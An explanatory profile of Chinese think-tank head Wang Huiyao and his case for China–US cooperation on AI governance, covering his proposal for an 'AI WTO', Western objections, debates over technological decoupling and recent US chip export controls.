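# Wang Huiyao on China–West cooperation in global AI governance

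## Who Wang Huiyao is and how his think tank works

Wang Huiyao (王辉耀), who publishes in English as Henry Huiyao Wang, heads the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing. He founded it in 2008 with Mabel Lu Miao, now its secretary-general, to study globalisation and China's part in it. Much of its work is arranging meetings between Chinese and Western policy figures. In public, Wang speaks mostly about trade, investment, migration and China–US relations. Since about 2023 he has also argued that China and the United States should talk about artificial intelligence (AI), that a world body should regulate it, and that cutting technological ties makes both countries less safe.

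Wang comes to AI as a generalist. CKGSB's *Huiyao Henry Wang*, a biography on the website of a Chinese business school, lists his expertise as globalisation, global governance, trade and investment, migration and talent, and China's foreign relations, but not AI. He also does not appear in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue that gathered opinion around the presidential summit of May 2026 from specialists at Tsinghua and Fudan universities and a large foreign-policy institute in Beijing. Unlike many such specialists, Wang has a long list of Western contacts and a yearly event at which to use it.

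### From the trade ministry to CCG

Wang earned his first degree in English and American literature at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, then joined the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation, the forerunner of today's Ministry of Commerce. He was in charge of Chinese companies going abroad there, according to *Henry (Huiyao) WANG*, a biography posted online by the Global Solutions Initiative, which hosts conferences. He then did graduate study at Windsor and Western Ontario in Canada and at Manchester in England. He became chief trade representative for the Quebec government's office in Hong Kong and Greater China, then managing director for Asia at the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin. He was also a vice-president at AMEC-AGRA, another engineering firm.

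Wang then held two American fellowships, as a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He later drew on them for articles and books about how American think tanks work. The biographies agree on these details, but hosts usually print what a speaker sends them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Wang became a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2015, according to the Wilson Center's *Huiyao Wang* and the CKGSB biography. The premier appoints counsellors, who give advice but do not run ministries. The title is easy to confuse with state councillor, a senior government rank just below vice-premier. In CCG's own transcript of its 2026 Munich event, the heading above Wang's speech correctly gives his title as "Former Counsellor of China's State Council", but the guest list has "former State Counsellor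 of the People's Republic of China", which suggests a much higher rank than he ever held.

Wang had left his post as counsellor by June 2024, when Europaforum's *Dr. Henry Huiyao WANG* (2024) described him as a former counsellor. The biography also lists him as vice-chairman of an association under the Ministry of Commerce and a board member of two bodies that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs supervises. CCG calls itself non-governmental, though its founder has moved in official circles throughout. Critics put more weight on his past posts in organisations under the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that manages relations with influential people outside the Party.

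### Track II dialogue, and what CCG does with it

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II is dialogue in which scholars, former officials, executives and editors discuss policy without representing anyone. They can try out an idea without committing a government to it, and they can keep meeting when ministries have stopped speaking to each other.

Some of CCG's events fit that description exactly. Wang has recalled hosting a discussion between Michael Froman, a former US Trade Representative who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations, and Chen Deming, a former Chinese trade minister. The two had held similar posts, but neither could still make commitments for his government. CCG also brings material from abroad to Chinese readers. Miao told guests in Munich in 2025 that her staff had translated that year's conference report into Chinese and circulated it in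 policy circles in Beijing.

CCG's best-known regular event is its side event each February at the Munich Security Conference, a gathering of political leaders, ministers, officers and analysts in Germany. Side events run alongside the main programme, and an outside organisation chooses the subject and most of the guests. Two transcripts, from 2025 and 2026, give a fair idea of how CCG runs its event.

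The 2025 event was a lunch, which Miao opened and Wang moderated, according to the *Transcript* in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Wang announced at the start that two senior Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the economist Yao Yang of Peking University, would speak first. Three foreign guests would then reply, followed by the rest of the table. The guests were Froman, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister. The Chinese scholars therefore set the terms of the discussion, but the foreign guests were free to attack those terms, and Froman did. He said that years of American talks with China about economic reform had been "falling on deaf ears", and that the United States had since taken up protectionism and industrial policy itself.

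A year later the subject was global value chains, meaning production that firms spread across many countries. The Center for China and Globalization's *CCG's official side event at Munich Security Conference* (2026) opens with Miao listing the speakers. Wang then thanked Benedikt Franke, the conference's chief executive, for what Wang called a joint event, and gave him the floor. Franke praised CCG as "such a loyal friend of the conference" that had kept coming when criticism of China there was harsh, and he promised to keep making room for divergent views on China and for Chinese institutions. His welcome is good evidence that the organisers value CCG as a guest, but not that they share its views.

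Wang asked how to keep supply chains resilient without restricting them, whether regional chains could serve as building blocks for a wider system, and how to stop countries using minerals and technology as weapons. Each guest then had about five minutes. Froman answered that diversification is the first rule of managing risk, and that each government had now used the other's dependence as a weapon, Washington through export controls and Beijing through licences for critical minerals. Allison put the odds of war between a rising and a ruling power at about 75 per cent and spent the rest of his time on the 25 per cent chance of avoiding it.

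Five minutes is enough for a speaker to state a position but hardly enough to negotiate one. The guest list also doesn't quite fit the label Track II. Its 35 names, counting Wang's, include a British deputy national security adviser, officials from two US government bodies, a member of the German parliament and two senior colonels from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. Diplomats often call a meeting that mixes serving officials with private experts Track 1.5. But the list shows only whom CCG expected. Miao introduced the people on it as speakers and added that perhaps not everyone was listed. Attendance can be confirmed only for those who speak in the transcript of the discussion.

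CCG put its account of the 2026 event online within a month, and it released the 2025 transcript, made from an audio recording, before the speakers had reviewed it. The 2026 list also includes the editors of the *Financial Times*, *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*. Anyone speaking under those conditions is on the record. That helps outsiders learn what CCG's guests think, but it makes the events a poor setting for quietly testing a concession, which Track II is supposed to allow.

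AI gets little attention at these events. In 2025 Wang's opening remarks included one sentence on it, about the declaration that 61 countries had signed at that month's AI summit in Paris. He introduced Xue as an AI expert who had just come from the summit and invited him to talk about technology, but Xue spoke instead about China's next five-year plan, with AI as one item under the digital economy. In 2026 Wang's opening remarks did not mention AI. Chinese speakers can also raise the subject elsewhere in Munich. According to AI Safety in China, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, used the 2026 conference to urge cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

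CCG describes itself as the only institution from mainland China to host an official side event there. Its accounts of how long it has done so differ slightly. In its 2026 account, CCG says it was invited for "eight consecutive years", which would put the first event in 2019. But Miao said in 2025 that CCG had been a partner since 2018 and had co-hosted an event every year since. The two accounts would agree if CCG did not count 2021, when the pandemic moved the conference online, but this is a guess.

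Wang has a second European platform in the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting on global governance that began in 2018. The World Economic Forum's *Wang Huiyao* and Institut Montaigne's *Dr. Henry Huiyao Wang* both list him on its steering committee. Neither biography is dated, but Institut Montaigne's is more recent, since it calls him a former State Council counsellor and the other lists him as a current one. He therefore probably stayed on the committee for some time after leaving the State Council role, but the biographies don't show whether he is still a member in late 2026. Justin Vaïsse, the Forum's founder and director general, is in turn on CCG's guest list for Munich in 2026 and among the 2025 speakers.

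### Official talks between China and the United States on AI

While CCG was holding its lunches, the two governments barely discussed AI. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions or joint statement from that meeting, though both governments said they were satisfied that it had taken place. Diplomats and technology advisers chaired it. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, relayed by the newsletter Geopolitechs, they were Yang Tao, who ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House.

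Later in 2024 the two sides agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which AI Safety in China traces to the Geneva meeting. The official channel was then inactive for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, called this gap remarkable given how fast the technology is moving.

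The gap began to close when President Donald Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental AI dialogue, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing gave no agenda. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted talks aimed at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and thought they might begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi's visit to the United States that month. Before the talks, the White House science adviser and China's science minister spoke informally on the margins of a G20 meeting in North Carolina,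 according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

The September talks took place on Sunday 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York for a round of trade consultations and, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The headline omits that qualification, although the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. The New York talks were held at a higher level than those in Geneva and by different officials. Allison had told CCG's guests in February that Trump had picked his Treasury Secretary, not his Secretary of State, to deal with Beijing, and that channel now covered AI as well as tariffs.

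Bessent said afterwards that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents. He hoped the two sides could reach a common view of the main dangers, including AI agents that get out of control, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報). Xi and Trump confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. The two governments then described the agreement differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief Chinese bulletin, referred only to artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out a more substantive problem in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the line,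 or what each side would have to tell the other.

Over the autumn, both governments set out what they wanted from the next round, due in November. Foreign minister Wang Yi, who is not related to Wang Huiyao, called for joint work on rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent described more practical aims in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), saying the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

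Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing reads the agreement the same way, it would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the major unresolved disputes. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the AI dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still had a caption listing the next round for November. Abiri proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

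## His case for China–US talks and a world body for AI

Wang makes the same argument about AI that he makes about most international problems. The United States and China face dangers that neither can handle alone, so they should talk, agree on common rules and bring other countries in. He has made this case for AI in short passages of columns and speeches on wider subjects. Between 2024 and 2026, his proposals expanded from agreements between the two governments to a world regulator.

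### From bilateral agreements to a world body

In May 2024, shortly after the Geneva talks on AI, Wang published the written version in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, as *Stakes have never been higher for US-China cooperation*. He called peace the most pressing challenge facing humanity, followed by climate change, AI, and reform of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

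His main evidence that the two powers can work together came from the Middle East. After Israel struck an Iranian consular building in Damascus that April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken phoned China's foreign minister and asked him to urge restraint on Tehran. Wang Huiyao wrote that the Chinese intervention "no doubt helped temper" Iran's response. Iran still fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and it is hard to say how much worse its response would have been without the call. The example also fits AI poorly, because Washington and Beijing were trying to restrain a third country, whereas with AI each would have to restrain its own companies.

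He asked the two governments to work on international norms and standards for developing and using AI. He said bilateral agreements on "AI ethics and safety protocols" could reduce the risks, but didn't say which risks, which systems the agreements should cover or how either side would check the other. He was more specific about climate change, where he could build on an existing treaty rather than the one inconclusive meeting he had for AI. There he proposed joint funding for renewable energy research, shared green technology and financial help for developing countries.

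Wang wanted the United States and China to push for reforms that give developing countries a larger say in global bodies, because he thought this would make those bodies more legitimate and effective. By the same reasoning, AI rules that the two countries wrote for themselves would carry little weight elsewhere.

Wang cited the Paris declaration on AI at Munich in February 2025 but did not mention that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign it, a refusal recorded in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. His argument depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing, so the missing American signature was a serious gap. By June, according to China Focus, Washington had also removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

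Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister and one of Wang's guests, put the burden on Beijing instead. She said she would be watching how much "skin in the game" China was ready to put into building spaces for cooperation, and gave AI as her first example. According to Pekingnology's transcript, Wang discussed climate change and trade with Europe in his reply but did not address AI.

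Wang went furthest a year later, in answer to a question from Jude Blanchette, who holds a chair in China research at the American think tank RAND Corporation. Blanchette asked him and Michael Froman how their countries would deal with AI and quantum technology over the next five or ten years, and whether there was room for multilateral agreements to regulate them. Blanchette assumed that governments would keep worrying about depending on one another. "We're not going back to 1995," he said. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened that year.

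According to the Center for China and Globalization's transcript, Wang spent most of his answer on Chinese investment abroad and the movement of talent, then gave two sentences to AI. He called such technologies "very dangerous" and said the world needed an "AI Global Council" and an "AI WTO" so that countries could discuss the issues and regulate them "before they get out of control". He expected the United States, China, the European Union and the Global South to keep the effort going.

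Wang didn't make clear whether the council and the AI WTO are one body or two, and he didn't answer Blanchette's question about how American and Chinese regulation would differ. This may be because, as he had just said, time was running out. Froman spoke next, about which trade the two countries should cut and which they should keep, and didn't address the idea of a world body.

### What an AI WTO would have to do

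The comparison is a natural one for Wang, a former trade official. In the same answer, he credited the WTO, which China joined in 2001, with bringing multinational companies to China and making it the world's manufacturing hub. But he gave no design for an AI version. What it would need has to be inferred from how the WTO works, so the analysis here is not Wang's own plan.

The WTO is a set of agreements among more than 160 members about how they treat each other's trade. Members exchange promises, such as a maximum tariff on each type of good, and generally must extend the same terms to every other member. They must notify one another of subsidies and new technical rules, and committees question them about them. A government that believes another has broken a promise first asks for consultations. If those fail, it can take the case to a panel, usually of three people, whose ruling either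 side may appeal. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs to match the trade it has lost.

WTO dispute settlement can work even against a superpower. In 2008 Canada complained about an American law that made shops label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and Mexico soon did the same. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators allowed them to retaliate against about $1 billion of American trade a year. Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork within two weeks.

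An AI agreement would need promises that governments can exchange, as they do tariff cuts. Cutting a tariff helps exporters on the other side, so governments can trade one cut for another. Countries could likewise promise to test powerful models before release, or to report serious incidents within a few days. Each country's caution would slow its own work but benefit the other, so both would have something to offer. But a dangerous model is much harder to define than a tariff rate, and the definition would need frequent revision as models improve. Governments would also have to make private companies keep the promises.

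Checking compliance is harder still. The WTO works without inspectors because tariffs are public, and an exporter who has to pay an illegal one will complain to its own government. But if a Chinese or American AI company skips a safety test, no foreign firm loses a sale, and people abroad may never find out. An AI body would therefore need its own sources of information, such as outside testers working in companies, or records of the chips and electricity that data centres use. Very large training runs are difficult to hide, but copying or modifying a finished model takes far less equipment. A government that uses its best models for military work is also unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine them.

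In trade, a country can respond to a breach by withdrawing roughly what the other side has taken. Retaliating in kind over AI safety would leave both countries less safe, as it would if Beijing allowed the release of an untested model and Washington responded by dropping its own tests. The penalty would have to take another form, perhaps shutting the offender's models out of foreign markets or denying it chips, but Wang opposes technological restrictions of that kind. Delay would also matter, since the meat case took seven years and a tariff cannot undo an accident.

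National security might defeat the scheme before it reached any of these stages. WTO rules let members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security, and the United States maintains that no panel may review that judgment. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports, the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to discuss national security. Both governments treat advanced AI as a security matter, so either could use the same exception to escape almost any ruling it disliked.

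The name "AI WTO" is also misleading, because the WTO mostly stops governments from restricting trade, while Wang wants a body that would restrict a technology. An AI body that worked like the WTO might strike down export controls and national safety rules as trade barriers. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade is closer to what he asked for in 2024. It encourages members to base their product rules on international standards, and it presumes that rules which follow those standards are not unnecessary obstacles to trade. If countries accepted a common safety test for AI models, a developer that passed it once could sell in many markets, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part.

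The WTO is currently a poor model. Successive American administrations have blocked appointments to its appeals court, which has not had enough judges to hear a case since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. China, the European Union and some other members have agreed on a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

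Froman had told Wang as much at the Munich lunch in 2025. He said countries would have to find a new set of rules, and "It's not gonna be the WTO rules." He argued that Washington could no longer support a system in which China pursued its own interests at the expense of everyone else. Froman, a former trade negotiator, is not hostile to trade agreements, so his remark suggests that the name Wang chose would hurt the idea in Washington.

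Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, gave a more hopeful example at the 2026 event, before Blanchette asked his question. He recalled the shock when the United States proposed adding services to talks that had always been about goods. The negotiations that followed produced new agreements and led to the WTO. So the trade system has taken in an unfamiliar subject before, although that round lasted more than seven years, a very long time in AI. Türk himself proposed only a WTO working group to study recent experience with tariffs.

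An AI body could start on that scale, since notification and regular questioning need no court or penalties. Washington and Beijing have already agreed in principle on an emergency line for AI incidents. The South China Morning Post's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* proposes a similarly light arrangement in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. The proposal is only an outline, but it specifies what governments would promise more exactly than Wang does.

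### How his idea compares with Beijing's

China's government had called for international rules on AI before Wang's column. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. It also stressed respect for national sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing the technology. Wang had an early chance to promote the initiative when he opened a CCG forum in Beijing on the state of the global order five days later. His welcome address, as printed in CCG's transcript, covered geopolitical risk, climate change and relations with Europe but not AI. Organisers' welcomes tend to be short and general, so little can be inferred from the omission.

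Beijing moved from stating principles to seeking an organisation in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI body at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Cao (2025), in *Nation boosts global AI governance*, presents the proposal as a continuation of Xi's initiative. Li warned that without coordination AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to SHIO's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), an article on a Shanghai government website.

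The result was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), established in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua reported that representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement as founding members. The head of a digital economy institute in Singapore told Xinhua that rules made by a handful of countries or companies could not represent the world. He added that governance would create a new technological inequality if it only controlled risks and did nothing to help developing countries get computing power, data and skilled people.

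Wang did not mention WAICO when he called for an AI WTO. The organisation was still a proposal, five months from being founded, and he was answering an unexpected question with little time left. He may have thought it too weak, or too Chinese for an audience in Munich, or it may not have occurred to him. A colleague, a senior fellow at CCG, had welcomed Li's proposal in China Daily and compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which 25 member states govern by consensus.

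CERN and the WTO are very different models. CERN's members pay for equipment that none of them would build alone, and they don't need to police one another. The features of WAICO that the Singapore scholar praised, including wider participation and help with skills and computing, fit CERN's cooperative model. But Wang asked for regulation, and if he meant the WTO comparison seriously, he wants an organisation with more power over its members than cooperation requires.

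His views on the UN are closer to the official line. Wang argues in *Beyond 1945* that the world still needs the UN and that no institution has greater legitimacy, but that the Security Council badly needs reform. *China-led SCO is a critical salve* makes a similar case for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional grouping that includes China, Russia and India. He says it can help sustain global order while the UN is paralysed, without trying to replace it. China's government took much the same position in a June 2026 white paper. The South China Morning Post reported that Beijing promised to defend the UN's "central" role, saw no need to replace the existing system and presented itself as a champion of rules for AI.

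China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October 2025 that China supports the UN in leading the global governance of AI, according to Red Hot Cyber, a technology news site. By then the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which already offers some of what Wang Huiyao wanted from a council. Yet China has also founded a separate organisation with its own treaty, which doesn't fit easily with its support for the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". An AI WTO would raise the same difficulty, since the WTO is not a UN agency either.

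Wang and his government hold nearly the same position on direct talks with Washington. He wrote in 2024 that China and the United States had a shared moral responsibility to deal with AI and other global problems together. After the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together on developing and governing AI, Xinhua reported.

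### Objections to China's approach

Western critics doubt that rules shaped by Beijing would be good. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that China's framework puts sovereignty, state control and cooperation between states first, gives little attention to anyone outside government, and makes no commitments on rights. She also warns that the Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese models and spread as other countries adopt them.

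Her objection is a problem for Wang Huiyao's 2024 proposal. China's rules for generative AI require its output to reflect "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator may count political obedience as part of safety. A treaty on what his column called "AI ethics and safety protocols" could bring that definition into an international standard. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting the text to dangers that both governments recognise, such as AI agents that escape human control. Wang does not propose this limit in the statements considered here, and an AI WTO with a broad mandate would make it harder to maintain.

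Other critics focus on commercial advantage. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards lowers barriers for Chinese companies exporting their models and creates higher costs and political dilemmas for American firms. They count the 2023 initiative among a "flurry" of Chinese proposals, alongside a capacity-building plan in 2024 and an action plan in 2025. They are probably right that Beijing expects to benefit. But American companies also benefit when other countries adopt American standards, and a government with few AI companies of its own may care more about which offer comes with training and computing power. The scholar in Singapore made roughly this argument, though to China's state news agency.

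A different reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction and has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements, including one that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A later edition cites Xi's July 2026 speech on AI governance. A government can easily make such statements, and they don't answer the complaint about rights. But they show that Chinese officials have publicly accepted the premise of a safety agreement, which gives foreign negotiators something to hold them to.

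Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, finds similar signs among companies. She notes that the heads of the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to talk publicly about the need for safety assessments and about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. In a case for talks published in September 2026, Xiao accepts that they will not end the strategic competition, but wants them to manage shared risks and build technical confidence between the two sides. That is a smaller aim than creating a world regulator, and it does not require Washington and Beijing to agree on sovereignty or rights.

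## His case against technological decoupling, and the American reply

Just before he called for a world AI regulator, Wang told his guests in Munich that countries needed "recoupling rather than decoupling, so that we can be safer". Decoupling means cutting economic and technological ties between countries, and recoupling means rebuilding them. Wang was disputing governments' usual justification for decoupling, which is that it improves security.

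### Why he thinks ties make countries safer

Wang said in February 2026 that companies had for decades chosen where to make things by speed and cost, but that governments had since put security first. He called this an "obsession" and said their tariffs and sanctions had become a danger in themselves. According to the Center for China and Globalization's transcript, he said that countries, by each trying to secure their own link in the supply chain, are together "inadvertently digging a chasm that threatens us all".

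Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma. One state's precautions look like threats to another, which takes precautions of its own, and both end up less secure. Graham Allison's account of 2025, given at the same table, fits it fairly well. He described tariffs, a squeeze on rare-earth magnets and then a retreat by Trump. Wang's own evidence was weaker. He said the Munich Security Index showed that many countries now see tariffs, sanctions and isolation as the main sources of risk, but the index comes from opinion surveys, so it measures only how people perceive risks.

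He then argued that business has already tied countries together. Chinese firms, which once made goods in China for China, are now investing abroad. Wang pointed to Tesla and to Apple, which he said makes 80 per cent of its phones in China. "There is no security issue with that," he said.

Wang didn't explain why being "intertwined" would make countries "safer". The usual argument is that countries that depend on each other have more to lose from a conflict, but dependence also gives each side leverage over the other. Phones are also a convenient example, because a buyer can't do much military harm with one, whereas the same advanced chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks military targets.

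Two other speakers made points that complicated his argument. Shannon O'Neil of the Council on Foreign Relations said that world trade had grown by almost 6 per cent in the previous year, so global supply chains were far from collapsing. But direct trade between the United States and China had fallen, and electronics was among the industries moving fastest. Zhang Xiaoyan, from a Chinese institute for the information industry, described an "impossible triangle" of cost, efficiency and security. She disliked the trade-off, but by describing it she implicitly conceded that the cheapest supply chain may not be the safest.

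### The figures on talent

Wang also argued that people cross borders as freely as companies do. He said that Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, had put China's share of AI talent at 50 per cent and America's at 30. Huang did say something close to the figure for China. When he objected to limits on chip sales to China in 2025, he said that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese", according to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese*. That October, Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that about half of them are in China. A researcher from Wuhan who works in California counts towards the first figure but not the second. Neither report gives 30 per cent for the United States, and Huang had a commercial reason to stress China's share, since Nvidia might lose those researchers as customers.

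Conference data support Wang's 50 per cent figure. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, half of the researchers in 2025 had started out at Chinese universities, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Only 12 per cent had started at American ones. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports shares closer to both of Wang's figures for another conference, with more than half of the papers from mainland China and Hong Kong and about 32 per cent from the United States. But the article counts papers rather than researchers, and it came out three months after he spoke.

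The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions after years of bad relations, and only ten had left for Chinese employers. American AI therefore does rely on people from China. Younger researchers are choosing differently. Among those with first degrees from China, the share who remain there has more than doubled since 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. On this evidence, the flow of talent is weakening, though Wang said it was intensifying.

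He also said that ten million Chinese students had gone to the United States in the past 40 years or so. That can't be right, because China's education ministry counted only about 6.6 million people who went to study in any foreign country between 1978 and 2019. His figure for iPhones is more plausible, though Apple has been moving assembly to India to rely less on China.

Wang has said very little in public about American controls on chips. In Munich he quoted Xi's appeal to Trump to end the cycle of sanctions, but he mentioned no particular chip or export rule. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports that his government spoke much more directly in June 2026, when a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security. Wang may well agree,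 but his remarks don't show whether he would lift every control or keep some.

### Froman's selective decoupling

Michael Froman replied to Wang twice at the 2026 event. Early on, he described American export controls and Chinese mineral licences as weapons and said the licences had woken up much of the rest of the world. Contrary to Wang, he concluded that each side will try to depend less on the other now that both have shown what they can withhold, and that 2025 may have been the peak of globalisation. He added that Beijing had started this, with a strategy of depending little on other countries while keeping them dependent on China.

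Froman does not claim that the United States has kept to its principles. A year earlier, he had said of its turn to protectionism that "we have become Chinese", according to Pekingnology's transcript.

His second reply followed Wang's call for recoupling. The most optimistic outcome he could see was a world that decouples "selectively" and trades freely in most other things. While the two countries compete militarily and technologically, he said, "we are not going to give China our best chips, probably". He said most national security experts held that view, though the Trump administration might decide otherwise. China makes similar judgments, he added, when it shuts out American social media platforms and doesn't let foreigners use its data. He wanted the two sides to discuss what selective decoupling should cover and to limit it to military and intelligence matters and, to some extent,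 competitiveness. AI would be "a very difficult one", he said, because the line is hard to draw.

He also raised a problem that recoupling would not solve, China's $1.2 trillion trade surplus, and asked whether China would buy any manufactured goods from other countries or only soybeans and gas. Wang answered that time had run out.

Froman's position is more precise than Wang's, but the American record gives reason to doubt that a narrow list of restricted technologies would stay narrow. He borrowed the Biden administration's phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses. By December 2024 that administration had greatly expanded the controls, as CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) recounts. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the restrictions now cover biotechnology and green technology as well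 as chips and AI. Two Chinese scholars, Chen and Chen (2025), nevertheless take nearly the same position as Froman. In *Divergence without divorce*, they argue that hard decoupling would undermine both innovation and safety, but they favour "selective safeguards" and accept that Washington will protect military AI and classified data.

### What the chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list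 remote users in China. On 31 May, the department confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences for controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The largest change took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Until then, Chinese developers could rent American chips in data centres outside China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,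 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Since Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, the administration evidently thinks it can negotiate on AI and restrict chips at the same time. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls the new rules the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes but argues that significant ones remain.

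Before November, renting chips abroad was one of the main ways Chinese developers coped with the controls. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, gathered accounts from developers and officials at the Shanghai AI conference in July. Practitioners there said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leaders, so developers still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips through partners overseas. To compensate, Huawei links as many as 8,192 of its weaker chips into one system. This works for training, though it is expensive, but it does less to cut the cost of serving users. Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that the controls were "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because Chinese firms had built their workarounds into the way they operate.

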